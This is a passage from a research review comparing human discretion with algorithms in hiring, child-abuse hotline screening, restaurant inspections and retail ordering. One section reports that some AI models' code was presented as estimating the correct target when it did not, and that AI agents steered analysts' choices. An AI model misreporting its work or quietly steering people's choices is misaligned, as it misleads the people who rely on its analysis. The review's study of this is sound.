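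A firm that compared the two algorithms only on hires per interview would pick the supervised one. That comparison can suffer from omitted payoff bias because it leaves out what the firm learns for use in later years. In theory, exploration gives better results in the long run, but sixteen months of data do not show how soon, or whether the knowledge would make up for the five hires lost per hundred interviews. A firm that already has rich data and whose applicants change little may not have much left to learn.

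The gain in diversity may not be permanent either, because exploration bonuses fall as data accumulate. The gain will last only if the new applicants do well. It also depended partly on the algorithm knowing each applicant's race, ethnicity and gender. Without that information, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

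The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because most of the applicants they chose were never interviewed, which is the selective labels problem again. Li and colleagues first looked only at interviewed applicants. Among them, those with high algorithm scores were more likely to be hired, but those whom recruiters would typically favour were not. The researchers also ranked these applicants by the supervised algorithm and by a model of recruiters' choices. Where the two rankings disagreed, the firm had hired 17 to 20% of the algorithm's picks and 5 to 8% of the recruiter model's.

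But recruiters may do their most useful work by rejecting hopeless applicants, who never reach an interview. To estimate results for all $n$ applicants an algorithm would choose, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees who resembled people recruiters usually rejected:

$$\text{estimated hiring rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{Y_i}{e(x_i)}$$

The sum covers people whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. $Y_i$ is 1 if the firm hired the person, and $e(x_i)$ is the chance that recruiters would interview someone with that résumé. If recruiters interview one in twenty such people, each person they interview is counted as twenty.

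The 32% and 27% in the table come from this method, which assumes that recruiters did not act on private information. That assumption is more plausible here than in court, because the recruiters never met the applicants and the software reduced each résumé to standard fields. They did see some details that the algorithm lacked, such as a university's name rather than only its rank.

Li and colleagues tested whether recruiters could spot hidden quality, using the fact that applicants were randomly assigned to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot it, the few applicants whom strict recruiters chose to interview should have been hired more often than those whom lenient recruiters chose, but they were not. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned to a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either algorithm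 were also more likely to be hired.

The label itself is harder to defend, since it records the firm's own decision after interviews, including any interviewer biases. Recruiters might also have passed over easy hires in search of future stars. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data. In that group, people whom recruiters would have favoured were, if anything, less likely to earn top ratings or promotion. With so few people, this is only weak evidence against the idea that recruiters were looking for stars.

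### Letting an algorithm overrule the screeners

An experiment can avoid much of this guesswork by giving interviews to people whom screeners would have rejected. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports such an experiment at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company trained an algorithm to predict who would pass its interviews, then let it override experienced screeners' decisions in randomly chosen cases. The interviewers did not know who had selected each candidate.

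Candidates whom only the algorithm selected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners selected. They were 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many had no referral, no previous experience or a degree from a less prestigious college.

Part of the algorithm's advantage over human screeners came from candidates with stronger soft skills, including leadership and cultural fit. So a concern for fit, at least as interviewers measured it, does not explain the screeners' choices either.

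Cowgill's explanation is that inconsistent screeners had explored by accident. In the model, a screener earns a reward $r$ for each candidate who passes. One candidate has a better chance of passing, $p_1$ against $p_0$, but the screener has a bias $b$ towards the other. The screener picks the better candidate only if

$$r p_1 + \eta > r p_0 + b$$

where $\eta$ is random noise, such as the screener's mood that day. If $r$ is 10, the chances are 40% and 30%, and $b$ is 2, then $\eta$ must exceed 1. A perfectly consistent screener would never choose the better candidate, so the records would contain no evidence that such people can pass.

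Noise in a biased screener's choices puts some of the applicants the screener would usually reject into the data, but a little noise may not be enough to correct the bias. In Cowgill's model, applicants who aren't interviewed are recorded as failures, so even strong candidates have a low recorded success rate if they are rarely picked. In one numerical example, the better candidates have the higher recorded rate only if the screener picks them more than 43% of the time. With too little noise to reach that threshold, the algorithm would learn the screener's bias. An algorithm with an exploration bonus gets the same information more efficiently, because it deliberately chooses unfamiliar applicants.

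Screeners deferred to the algorithm when the company told them what it recommended. They may have realised that it predicted better, or, like some judges, they may have found it easier or safer to agree. Cowgill's results include productivity, so they cover more of what the company wanted than the label did. But the company could measure productivity only for people it hired, and nobody interviewed the applicants whom both the screeners and the algorithm rejected.

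### An AI interviewer with a human decision maker

In the experiments so far, an algorithm judged the applicants, but Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a system that only gathers information. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview by a human recruiter, an interview by an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

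| Share of all applications in each group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The last row shows a 17% improvement because the AI interviews led to more hires, not because new workers were less likely to quit. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there after a month. The extra hires are valuable to a company that always has vacancies, and the equal retention suggests that recruiters did not lower their standards in a way that affected early departures.

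The AI agent covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, against 5.5 for the recruiters, so the extra offers may reflect better information. But human interviewers also ended many more interviews early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough. Ending early saves the recruiter interviewing time, which isn't a concern when the AI agent conducts the interview. Recruiters also gave less weight to their own interview score and more to the language test when the AI agent had conducted the interview.

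One month is a short time, and the 2025 version of the paper does not directly measure job performance. A revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in productivity. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, notes that only some of the hires had performance records and that the three measures covered different workers and months. After the study, Jabarian became PSG's chief AI economist, an unpaid advisory post.

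Applicants have goals too. When they had a choice, 78% chose the AI agent, and those who did had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, later work with PSG found that offering the choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. A company that looked only at the quality and retention of its hires would miss that harm.

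*Better Together* reports two recent field experiments in which firms chose finalists using either résumés alone or information from AI interviews. Finalists chosen with the AI information were about 20 percentage points more likely to pass the final interview. As in the résumé studies, success here means approval by the firm's own interviewers.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) instead followed applicants' later careers. The AI assessment predicted their employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. Tracking careers relies less on one employer's verdict, but someone who does well in the wider labour market may still not be the person a particular team needed.

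## Child-abuse hotlines: what the score predicts and what the screener decides

Child welfare records show when someone reported a family and how the agency responded, but seldom what happened to the child at home. Hiring records have a similar gap, since they often show only whether a firm approved of an applicant.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year on its child maltreatment hotline, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county can't investigate every call, and investigations burden families. Call screeners decide whether to send an investigator (screening the call in) or not (screening it out). Callers often don't give enough information for this decision, so screeners can also look up county records on the family. In August 2016, the county also began giving screeners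 a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the tool, which estimated the chance that the county would place a child in foster care within two years and the chance that someone would call the hotline about the child again in that time. The tool used records of earlier child welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health treatment for everyone named in the call. It showed the screener the highest score that any child in the family received on either prediction. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

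The score predicts foster care placement and a second call to the hotline, neither of which measures maltreatment. The agency itself decides on placement, and a second call depends on how closely teachers and neighbours are watching.

The screener must decide whether the caller is describing abuse or neglect that someone should look into now. That decision can differ sharply from the score. The law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and may therefore get a low score. A child with a long history will get a high score even if the new call describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) presents the score and the screener's judgment as complementary, with the tool predicting future harm and the staff assessing the current referral. This works only if the staff know that the score is a prediction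 of future harm and not an assessment of the current call.

### What screeners make of the score

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed child welfare workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). According to Zhang and Coston's summary of the study, workers' use of the score depended on what they knew about a family's situation, pressure from their organisation, and mismatches they saw between the predictions and their own objectives. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that screeners in Allegheny County had little information about how the tool worked, found its behaviour unpredictable, and made a collaborative "game" of working it out.

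*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on the past and on particular risk factors, and lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to match it. Wildeman found no principled resistance to algorithms among the workers. However, people who give good reasons for ignoring a score can still make bad decisions.

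### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

A technical fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues check some of those decisions. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low, mostly by a small amount. The researchers calculated the correct scores and studied 11,802 calls on which screeners had a choice.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases mistakenly given the mandatory flag, not much below the 66% for all flagged cases.

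This is good evidence for letting screeners override the tool, but it concerns one kind of error. The screeners could look up the same records that the tool had misread, so they may have been correcting faulty inputs without adding anything about the child's present safety. The evidence doesn't show whether they would improve on a correctly calculated score.

Other results in the study favour the score. The county investigated about 45% of these calls both before and after it introduced the tool, but afterwards it chose more of the cases with high scores. The share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and the outcome compared here is the county's own decision to open a case.

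De-Arteaga and colleagues caution against treating every override as a sign of distrust. A screener may believe that a family is at high risk and still screen out the call because an investigator visited last month. Even an accurate risk score doesn't determine whether another visit is worthwhile.

### Racial gaps and a reversed result

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' decisions with the tool's scores. The county then told the researchers that the data contained errors, such as one identification number covering several children, and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated all the analyses with the corrected data. The table uses the corrected figures.

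| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, investigating all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, investigating only mandatory flags | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The researchers compare the second and third rows and conclude that screeners reduced the racial disparity by 10.8 points. Part of that difference could come from different investigation rates, since following the rule in the third row would mean investigating 58% of all children, well above the screeners' rate. But the last row shows that even a rule selecting only about 26% of children for investigation would have produced a larger racial disparity than the screeners did.

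This result favours discretion over automation, but it doesn't show that the tool made screeners fairer, because the racial gap in their decisions was only slightly larger before they had it. A smaller gap also doesn't always mean better decisions. If poverty or other hardship puts more Black children at risk, a rule that ignored this would leave some of them without help.

The correction also reversed an original finding. Measured against the tool's own labels, the tool alone had seemed more accurate than the screeners (51.0% against 46.5%), but with the corrected data it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate. They add that judging screeners on those labels is like rating a player's performance "at a game they are not actually playing".

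### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026; unrelated to the hiring paper of that name) tested a similar tool against outcomes that neither the agency nor the algorithm controlled. The developers of the Allegheny tool built this one too. Like later versions of the Allegheny tool, it predicted only whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The algorithm did not use the current allegation.

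In the Colorado county, teams of about five social workers discuss each report and decide together. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned whether the team could see the scores for each family, in a trial covering 4,681 children. They then searched statewide hospital records for signs of maltreatment, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits.

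Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but an index of six kinds of hospital visit was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it, and having it did not lead them to investigate more children with high scores. But when they had the score, the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm later, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Their notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history freed the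 teams to think about the present allegation. Some of the benefit could instead have come from the score reminding them that the history mattered.

State law ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that investigations had made no difference to children whom workers investigated but the algorithm would not have selected. Even with this assumption, which favours the algorithm, the algorithm alone did no better than workers who had the score, for any benefit of investigation that the researchers considered realistic. It would also have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than workers did without the score, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

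The trial also bears on Allegheny's mandatory flag. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Automatic investigation might have helped these children considerably when workers lacked the score, but there was much less room for it to help once they had it.

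These findings support giving workers a score and leaving the decision to them. But the evidence comes from one fairly wealthy, mostly white county, and the trial found no clear change in later referrals or removals. The trial was also part of a research programme led by the tool's developers. The finding that raised the most hope was a sharp fall in investigations of low-risk Black children, but the whole trial included only 170 Black children.

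### Families whom an investigation helped

If an investigation leads to treatment for a parent's addiction, nobody may need to call the hotline again. The family will then look low-risk in the records, even though it was at high risk until the county acted. This is an example of the decision dependency described earlier.

Suppose a county has 100 past calls about parents with an addiction and 100 about other families. Investigation helps the first group and makes no difference to the second.

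| | Parents with an addiction | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of another call after an investigation | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of another call if screened out | 40% | 20% |
| Share with another call, all 100 records | 16% | 20% |

An algorithm trained on all the records would rank the parents with an addiction as safer. If screeners followed it, they would stop investigating the families they had been helping most. Predicting the recorded outcomes more accurately would not prevent this, because the 16% figure accurately summarizes the records.

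The useful quantity is the risk if the county screens the call out. Let $T$ be 1 if the screener sends an investigator and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be the facts in the records, and let $Y(0)$ be the outcome that would follow if nobody investigated. The target is $E[Y(0)\mid X]$, the average of that outcome among families with the same recorded facts. Training on everyone estimates $E[Y\mid X]$ instead, which mixes both decisions. Under suitable assumptions, the records of screened-out families are enough to find the target:

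$$E[Y(0)\mid X] = E[Y(0)\mid X, T=0] = E[Y\mid X, T=0]$$

In the example, this gives 40% and 20%, which is the right order. Another method reaches the same target by giving more weight to screened-out families who resemble those that screeners usually investigate, much as Li and colleagues reweighted job applicants.

The first equality requires *conditional ignorability*, meaning that among families with the same recorded facts, the screener's choice is unrelated to what would happen without an investigation. The second requires *consistency*, meaning that a screened-out family's recorded outcome is the one that follows from being screened out. Investigating one family must also not affect another family's outcome. Finally, there must be *overlap*, meaning that some families with each set of recorded facts were screened out. Overlap fails for allegations that the law requires the county to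 investigate, but screeners don't decide those cases.

Conditional ignorability is the hardest assumption to believe at a hotline, because screeners hear details on the call that aren't in the algorithm's data. Perhaps the 20 parents with an addiction whom screeners left alone all had a grandmother living with them, and the other 80 would have had a 60% chance of another call without an investigation. The true risk for all 100 would then be 56%, but the corrected algorithm would still estimate 40%. Evidence that screeners make good use of what callers tell them is therefore also evidence against conditional ignorability, which the correction requires.

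Even a correct value of $E[Y(0)\mid X]$ does not show who would benefit from a visit. If the other families had a 50% risk that no investigation could change, they would rank first but would not benefit from a visit. Grimon and Mills think the social workers in their study may have considered how much a visit would help, which would help explain why decisions improved without more investigations of children with high scores.

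### Separating the faults in a label

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) represents these problems in one causal diagram. It uses the term *target variable bias* for systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the label in the data. The diagram's main variables translate easily to the hotline.

| Symbol | General meaning | At the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | Facts available to the algorithm | County records |
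| $Z$ | Facts that only the person has | What the caller says |
| $D$ | The decision | Whether to investigate |
| $Y^*$ | The outcome that matters | Harm to the child |
| $Y$ | The recorded label | Another call, or foster care |

Arrows in the diagram show what can cause what. Both $X$ and $Z$ influence the person's judgement, but only $X$ influences the algorithm's prediction. A separate measurement model connects $Y^*$ to $Y$. The decision can affect both $Y^*$ and $Y$, possibly in different directions. Guerdan and colleagues describe a medical programme that improves a patient's health while raising the cost of care, the proxy discussed earlier. Similarly, an investigation might make a child safer while increasing the chance of a foster care placement, since investigators are the people who can recommend one.

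The problems in the diagram need different fixes. Training only on screened-out families addresses the arrow from $D$ to $Y$, but not the difference between a hotline call and actual harm. A better measure of harm would still not include what the caller said. The first problem doesn't arise in some tasks, such as estimating the calories in a meal, because the estimate doesn't change the calories. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on people working with algorithms and found that only a small fraction had examined factors related to target variable bias. Many of the experiments measured decision quality by agreement with the label, which assumes that the label captures what the person was trying to achieve.

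The framework focuses on the target variable and leaves out other parts of the decision. For example, even if the county could measure every harm to a child, a screener's wish to spare a family an unnecessary intrusion would still be an omitted payoff.

### Asking a language model to write the predictor

Zhang and Coston tested whether AI models detect decision dependency when asked to build a predictor. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the problem, a list of variables and ten example rows, and asked for code. The tasks covered child welfare, health care and job training. In every case the right target was the outcome that would occur without the programme or investigation. They varied the instructions in seven ways and collected 9,240 responses.

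The table shows how often the code for the child welfare task used a suitable method.

| Instructions | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0% | 23% |
| How investigations affect outcomes and how screeners will use the predictions | 51% | 100% |
| Formal target, assumption and procedure | 99% | 100% |

Without a hint, 34 of the newer models' 150 child welfare responses were suitable. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of these and Claude Fable 5.1 produced seven, so the other three models almost always failed. The newer models succeeded without a hint in 78% of job-training responses but only 2% of health-care ones. The job-training data are famous in research on cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from that research.

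In 86 of the 150 child welfare responses that the newer models gave without a hint, the explanation mentioned decision dependency but the code did not deal with it. In 63 of those 86, the response included a warning that the code did not estimate the outcome that would occur without an investigation. A careful analyst could act on such a warning. The older models' responses with partial guidance were more concerning, because about 8% of them were presented as estimating the right target when the code or explanation was wrong.

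Full instructions solve this particular problem, but someone has to know enough to write them. Even when the researchers told the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, just 21% of the newer models' successful responses mentioned an assumption behind that method, compared with 2.4% of the older models'. The test used synthetic child welfare records, and another AI model did most of the grading, though its grading of the code agreed closely with a researcher's.

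Analysts may not correct a bad choice of target. Zhang and Coston cite *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment published by Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with AI agents. The researchers randomly chose which options each agent would favour. Analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, populations and weighting, and in 92% of choices about outcome measures alone, as reported earlier. Because the researchers chose the preferences at random, the agents were not simply favouring the best option. Analysts who ignored the agents would have agreed with them about half the time if each choice had two options. An agent's preference could therefore determine what an algorithm predicts before any judge, doctor or screener sees a score.

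### The case against deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object to the whole approach of using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They examined eight systems that do this, including the Allegheny tool, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven faults in each.

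This section has already covered two of the faults: a good prediction may not identify a good intervention, and the label may not match what matters. The others are training data that differ from the people the system will be used on, limits on how well anyone can predict people's lives, unequal errors between groups, the difficulty of contesting a decision, and people changing their behaviour in response to the system. In Allegheny County, the data cover families who use public services but not those who pay for private therapy, so the score may partly predict poverty. A high score doesn't show whether a child needs protection or the parents need money. Parents who fear the system may also avoid support, and a hostile neighbour can raise a family's score by calling the hotline.

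Ludwig and Mullainathan blame such failures on poor construction, but Wang and colleagues think the faults are inherent in the method. They conclude that agencies should have to justify each system before using it, and that critics should not have to prove harm first. Their alternatives include giving institutions enough resources to help everyone eligible, using partial lotteries, and setting public rules that rank broad categories of people. A lottery would be hard to defend for a child in immediate danger, but more money for family support would address some cases that a risk score can only rank.

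Their critique is strongest where the prediction determines the decision, so it weighs more heavily against the mandatory flag than against a score that workers can ignore. The Colorado trial provides the kind of justification they ask for, at least for one county, but it does not resolve their concern about contestability, since a family may never learn that it had a score.

The Allegheny tool's developers defended it partly on accuracy. In 2017 they reported 77% accuracy for foster care placement after an investigation and 73% for another referral after a call was screened out, and compared the tool to a mammogram. They later found that these estimates were too high because of data leakage, meaning that information that should have been kept out of the test made the tool look more accurate than it was. The scores can still be useful, but even if the original figures had been right, they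 would have measured only how well the tool predicted its labels, placement and re-referral.

The moral defence of using these tools is that screeners already make these decisions with limited time and scattered records. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that many agencies expect data-driven tools to improve families' outcomes significantly, and that on this view knowingly going without them can be unethical. It also notes that Allegheny County commissioned an ethical analysis by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill before introducing its tool and had the tool independently evaluated afterwards. According to Grimon and Mills, the evaluation found smaller racial disparities in the county's interventions but less clear effects on children's welfare.

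Agencies remain divided over whether to use these tools. Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022 after criticism of the Allegheny one. In February 2026, Grimon and Mills listed Pennsylvania, Colorado and California as states where counties have adopted such tools.

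## Restaurant inspections and shop orders: overriding for other goals

Child welfare workers gave reasons for disregarding a score, but the records seldom show whether those reasons led to better decisions. Inspectors and shop managers often override an algorithm for other goals, such as driving fewer miles or spreading work across the week, and researchers can more easily test whether the overrides served those goals.

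### Choosing which restaurants to inspect

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a 2016 pilot in the inspections department of a large American city. An earlier version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies the city as Boston. The department's 20 to 30 inspectors had to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them. The head inspector wanted them to start with the restaurants posing the greatest risk to public health. Keeping journeys short was a secondary aim.

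The pilot compared three rankings. Inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked them by their average number of past violations. A more elaborate algorithm, a random forest that averaged the predictions of many decision trees, also used reviews and business details from the website Yelp. Each violation counted for one, two or five points, depending on its severity.

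About every two weeks, the city gave each inspector a list that mixed the top choices from all three rankings in random order, and asked the inspector to work down it. The city said its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations but did not mention an algorithm, so inspectors are unlikely to have skipped those restaurants because they disliked algorithms.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points found |
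|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Elaborate algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The restaurants the algorithms chose had roughly 60 to 75% more violation points than those the inspectors chose, depending on how one counts restaurants that appeared in several rankings. The elaborate algorithm did no better than the simple one, although the pilot was too small to rule out a difference of about four points either way.

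Inspectors were half as likely to visit restaurants chosen by the algorithms as those they chose themselves. Nearly all of them favoured their own choices, so the result was not due to a few stubborn individuals.

Nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. If inspectors used their own knowledge to visit the dirtiest of the algorithms' choices, the table overstates the algorithms' performance. But if the inspectors' own unvisited choices were like the ones they visited, the elaborate algorithm's unvisited choices would have to average about 5 points for its advantage to disappear. That is less than half the average for its visited choices, so at least part of the advantage is probably real.

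### Checking the inspectors' reasons

Inspectors most often told city staff that they had departed from the list because it ignored distance. The complaint was fair, since following a randomly ordered list would have meant driving back and forth across the area. But Glaeser and colleagues found that the next restaurant inspectors drove to was often farther away than one the algorithms had chosen. If the closer restaurant also had more violations, it would have been the better choice however an inspector weighed distance against violations.

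However, the comparison covers one journey at a time. An inspector planning a whole day in one neighbourhood may have good reason to leave a nearby restaurant for another day.

The researchers found little sign that the inspectors were serving other goals either. The restaurants that only inspectors had ranked highly had gone 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 and 153 days for the two algorithms' choices, but these differences could be due to chance. The algorithms' choices had slightly more violations at every level of severity, so concern about the most dangerous kitchens does not explain the overrides. Inspectors also did not clearly favour popular restaurants, where poor hygiene could harm more people.

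In the 2024 journal version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues conclude that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to consider other organisational goals, but that doing so did not improve outcomes. An inspector can override a recommendation out of real concern for travel distance and still choose a poor route.

Prediction mistakes may explain some of the rest. People involved in the pilot said inspectors expected more violations at chains, seafood restaurants and older or cheaper businesses. The restaurants inspectors chose were older, averaging 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for those the algorithms chose. The other differences were small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

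The inspectors' ranking also makes it hard to separate forecasting mistakes from other goals, because the city asked inspectors which restaurants they intended to visit first rather than asking them to predict violations. If inspectors considered travel or overdue visits when ranking, some of the gap in violations reflects those goals and not poor forecasting.

The pilot did not test fairness between neighbourhoods. Ho, a legal scholar, argues that using big data to target food inspections would move enforcement away from minority and immigrant areas. An inspector who wanted to protect diners in those areas could have reason to resist such a ranking. Past violations are also an imperfect proxy, because they partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were.

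Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed 29 inspection departments covering 37 cities. All let inspectors decide which restaurants to visit first, and more than 70% considered this discretion very important. One manager explained that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention around the start of the season. Another said that food may sit out all day at a small hamburger restaurant but for only 15 or 20 minutes at a busy chain. Two departments said that discretion helped prevent burnout, a goal that no measure of violations would capture.

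Seven departments had used data to guide inspections. Those that had tried sophisticated methods later replaced them with simpler ones. In one department, 39% of 36 inspectors had never used the recommendations. The pilot city eventually ended its programme as well.

### Supermarket orders moved off busy days

Store managers are a clearer case of people overriding a system to serve a goal it was not designed for. Many supermarkets use software that recommends what each store should order and when. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) compared these recommendations with managers' actual orders for 19,417 product-store combinations at five stores in one chain. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

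A hypothetical example shows why this might make sense. A store's staff can shelve 100 cases a day in normal hours. Each extra case costs $2 in overtime, and holding a case costs $0.10 a day. The system orders 60 cases for Thursday and 160 for Saturday, and the manager moves 40 of Saturday's cases to Thursday. The move adds $8 in holding costs but saves $80 in overtime. A system that counts only holding costs would record the move as a mistake that cost $8.

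In symbols, let $n$ be the number of cases moved, $d$ the number of days, $h$ the daily cost of holding a case and $w$ the saving in handling per case. The total cost changes by

$$\Delta C = n\,(hd - w)$$

The system sets $w$ to zero, so it never recommends the move. A manager who cares about handling should move an order whenever the holding cost, $hd$, is less than the handling saving, $w$. If the manager moves products that cost up to fifty cents a case to hold but not those that cost more, the manager values the handling saving at about fifty cents a case. The missing cost can be estimated from the overrides if they follow a pattern like this.

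Van Donselaar and colleagues looked for such a pattern without asking managers for their reasons. They identified product characteristics that might lead a manager to bring an order forward, such as case size relative to average demand, available shelf space and uncertainty of demand. Using regression, they found that these characteristics predicted which orders managers moved. The researchers inferred that managers were considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that come from keeping products in stock, both of which the system ignored.

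They then used the regression to adjust the system's advice as managers would have. The published version, *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), links this method to management coefficients theory. The theory holds that experienced managers respond to the right things on average but inconsistently, so a rule fitted to their past decisions can outperform them. The new rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same average days of inventory.

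This result supports the idea that managers were saving on handling, because the rule learned from their choices also improved the workload. It is weaker evidence that they were increasing sales, since the reported improvement is in workload. It also comes from only five stores.

Changes in the timing of orders do not always reveal a sensible goal. In another field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), managers postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The researchers attribute this to behavioural biases. But managers in the supermarket study also ordered on days when the system advised against it, and their choices made sense only after researchers compared them with busy days and product characteristics.

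### Merchants who kept slow-selling car parts

An algorithm at an American car-parts retailer recommended removing underperforming products from particular stores. The merchants who decide what the stores should stock rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). They may have been using private information to pursue the same goal as the algorithm.

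In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha report a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the merchants' overrides, while a random selection of other stores ignored them and followed the algorithm. The experiment avoided the selective labels problem because the researchers could see what happened both when a store kept a product and when a similar store removed it.

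The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. This loss resembles the findings on managers who overruled job tests and on the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues. But the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products that were new to the market, and reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

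New products have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. Suppliers therefore hear about demand before the retailer does. Merchants said in interviews that they often exchanged this kind of information with suppliers. A retailer could use that knowledge by letting merchants override the algorithm only for new products.

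The results for older products are harder to interpret. The merchants may have misjudged demand, or they may have wanted to offer a full range so that customers would keep coming back, a benefit that one year's profits may not fully capture. The experiment shows that the overrides were costly over the year, but not why merchants made them.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports a later experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which then set stock levels. Their changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The sample included 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers, according to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix.

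*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, reports that the merchants' changes helped most with products that had high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. Letting people add information to a forecast may work better than letting them reject the final decision, but the two experiments cannot establish this because they involved different tasks.

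The later study also found that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring higher profits. Ten unsold engines cost a shop much more than ten unsold light bulbs, but a simple count of forecasting errors treats them alike. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse. Some planners may raise a forecast to avoid empty shelves, a goal that a test of accuracy does not measure. The company could instead include the cost of empty shelves in its ordering rule and leave the forecast unchanged.

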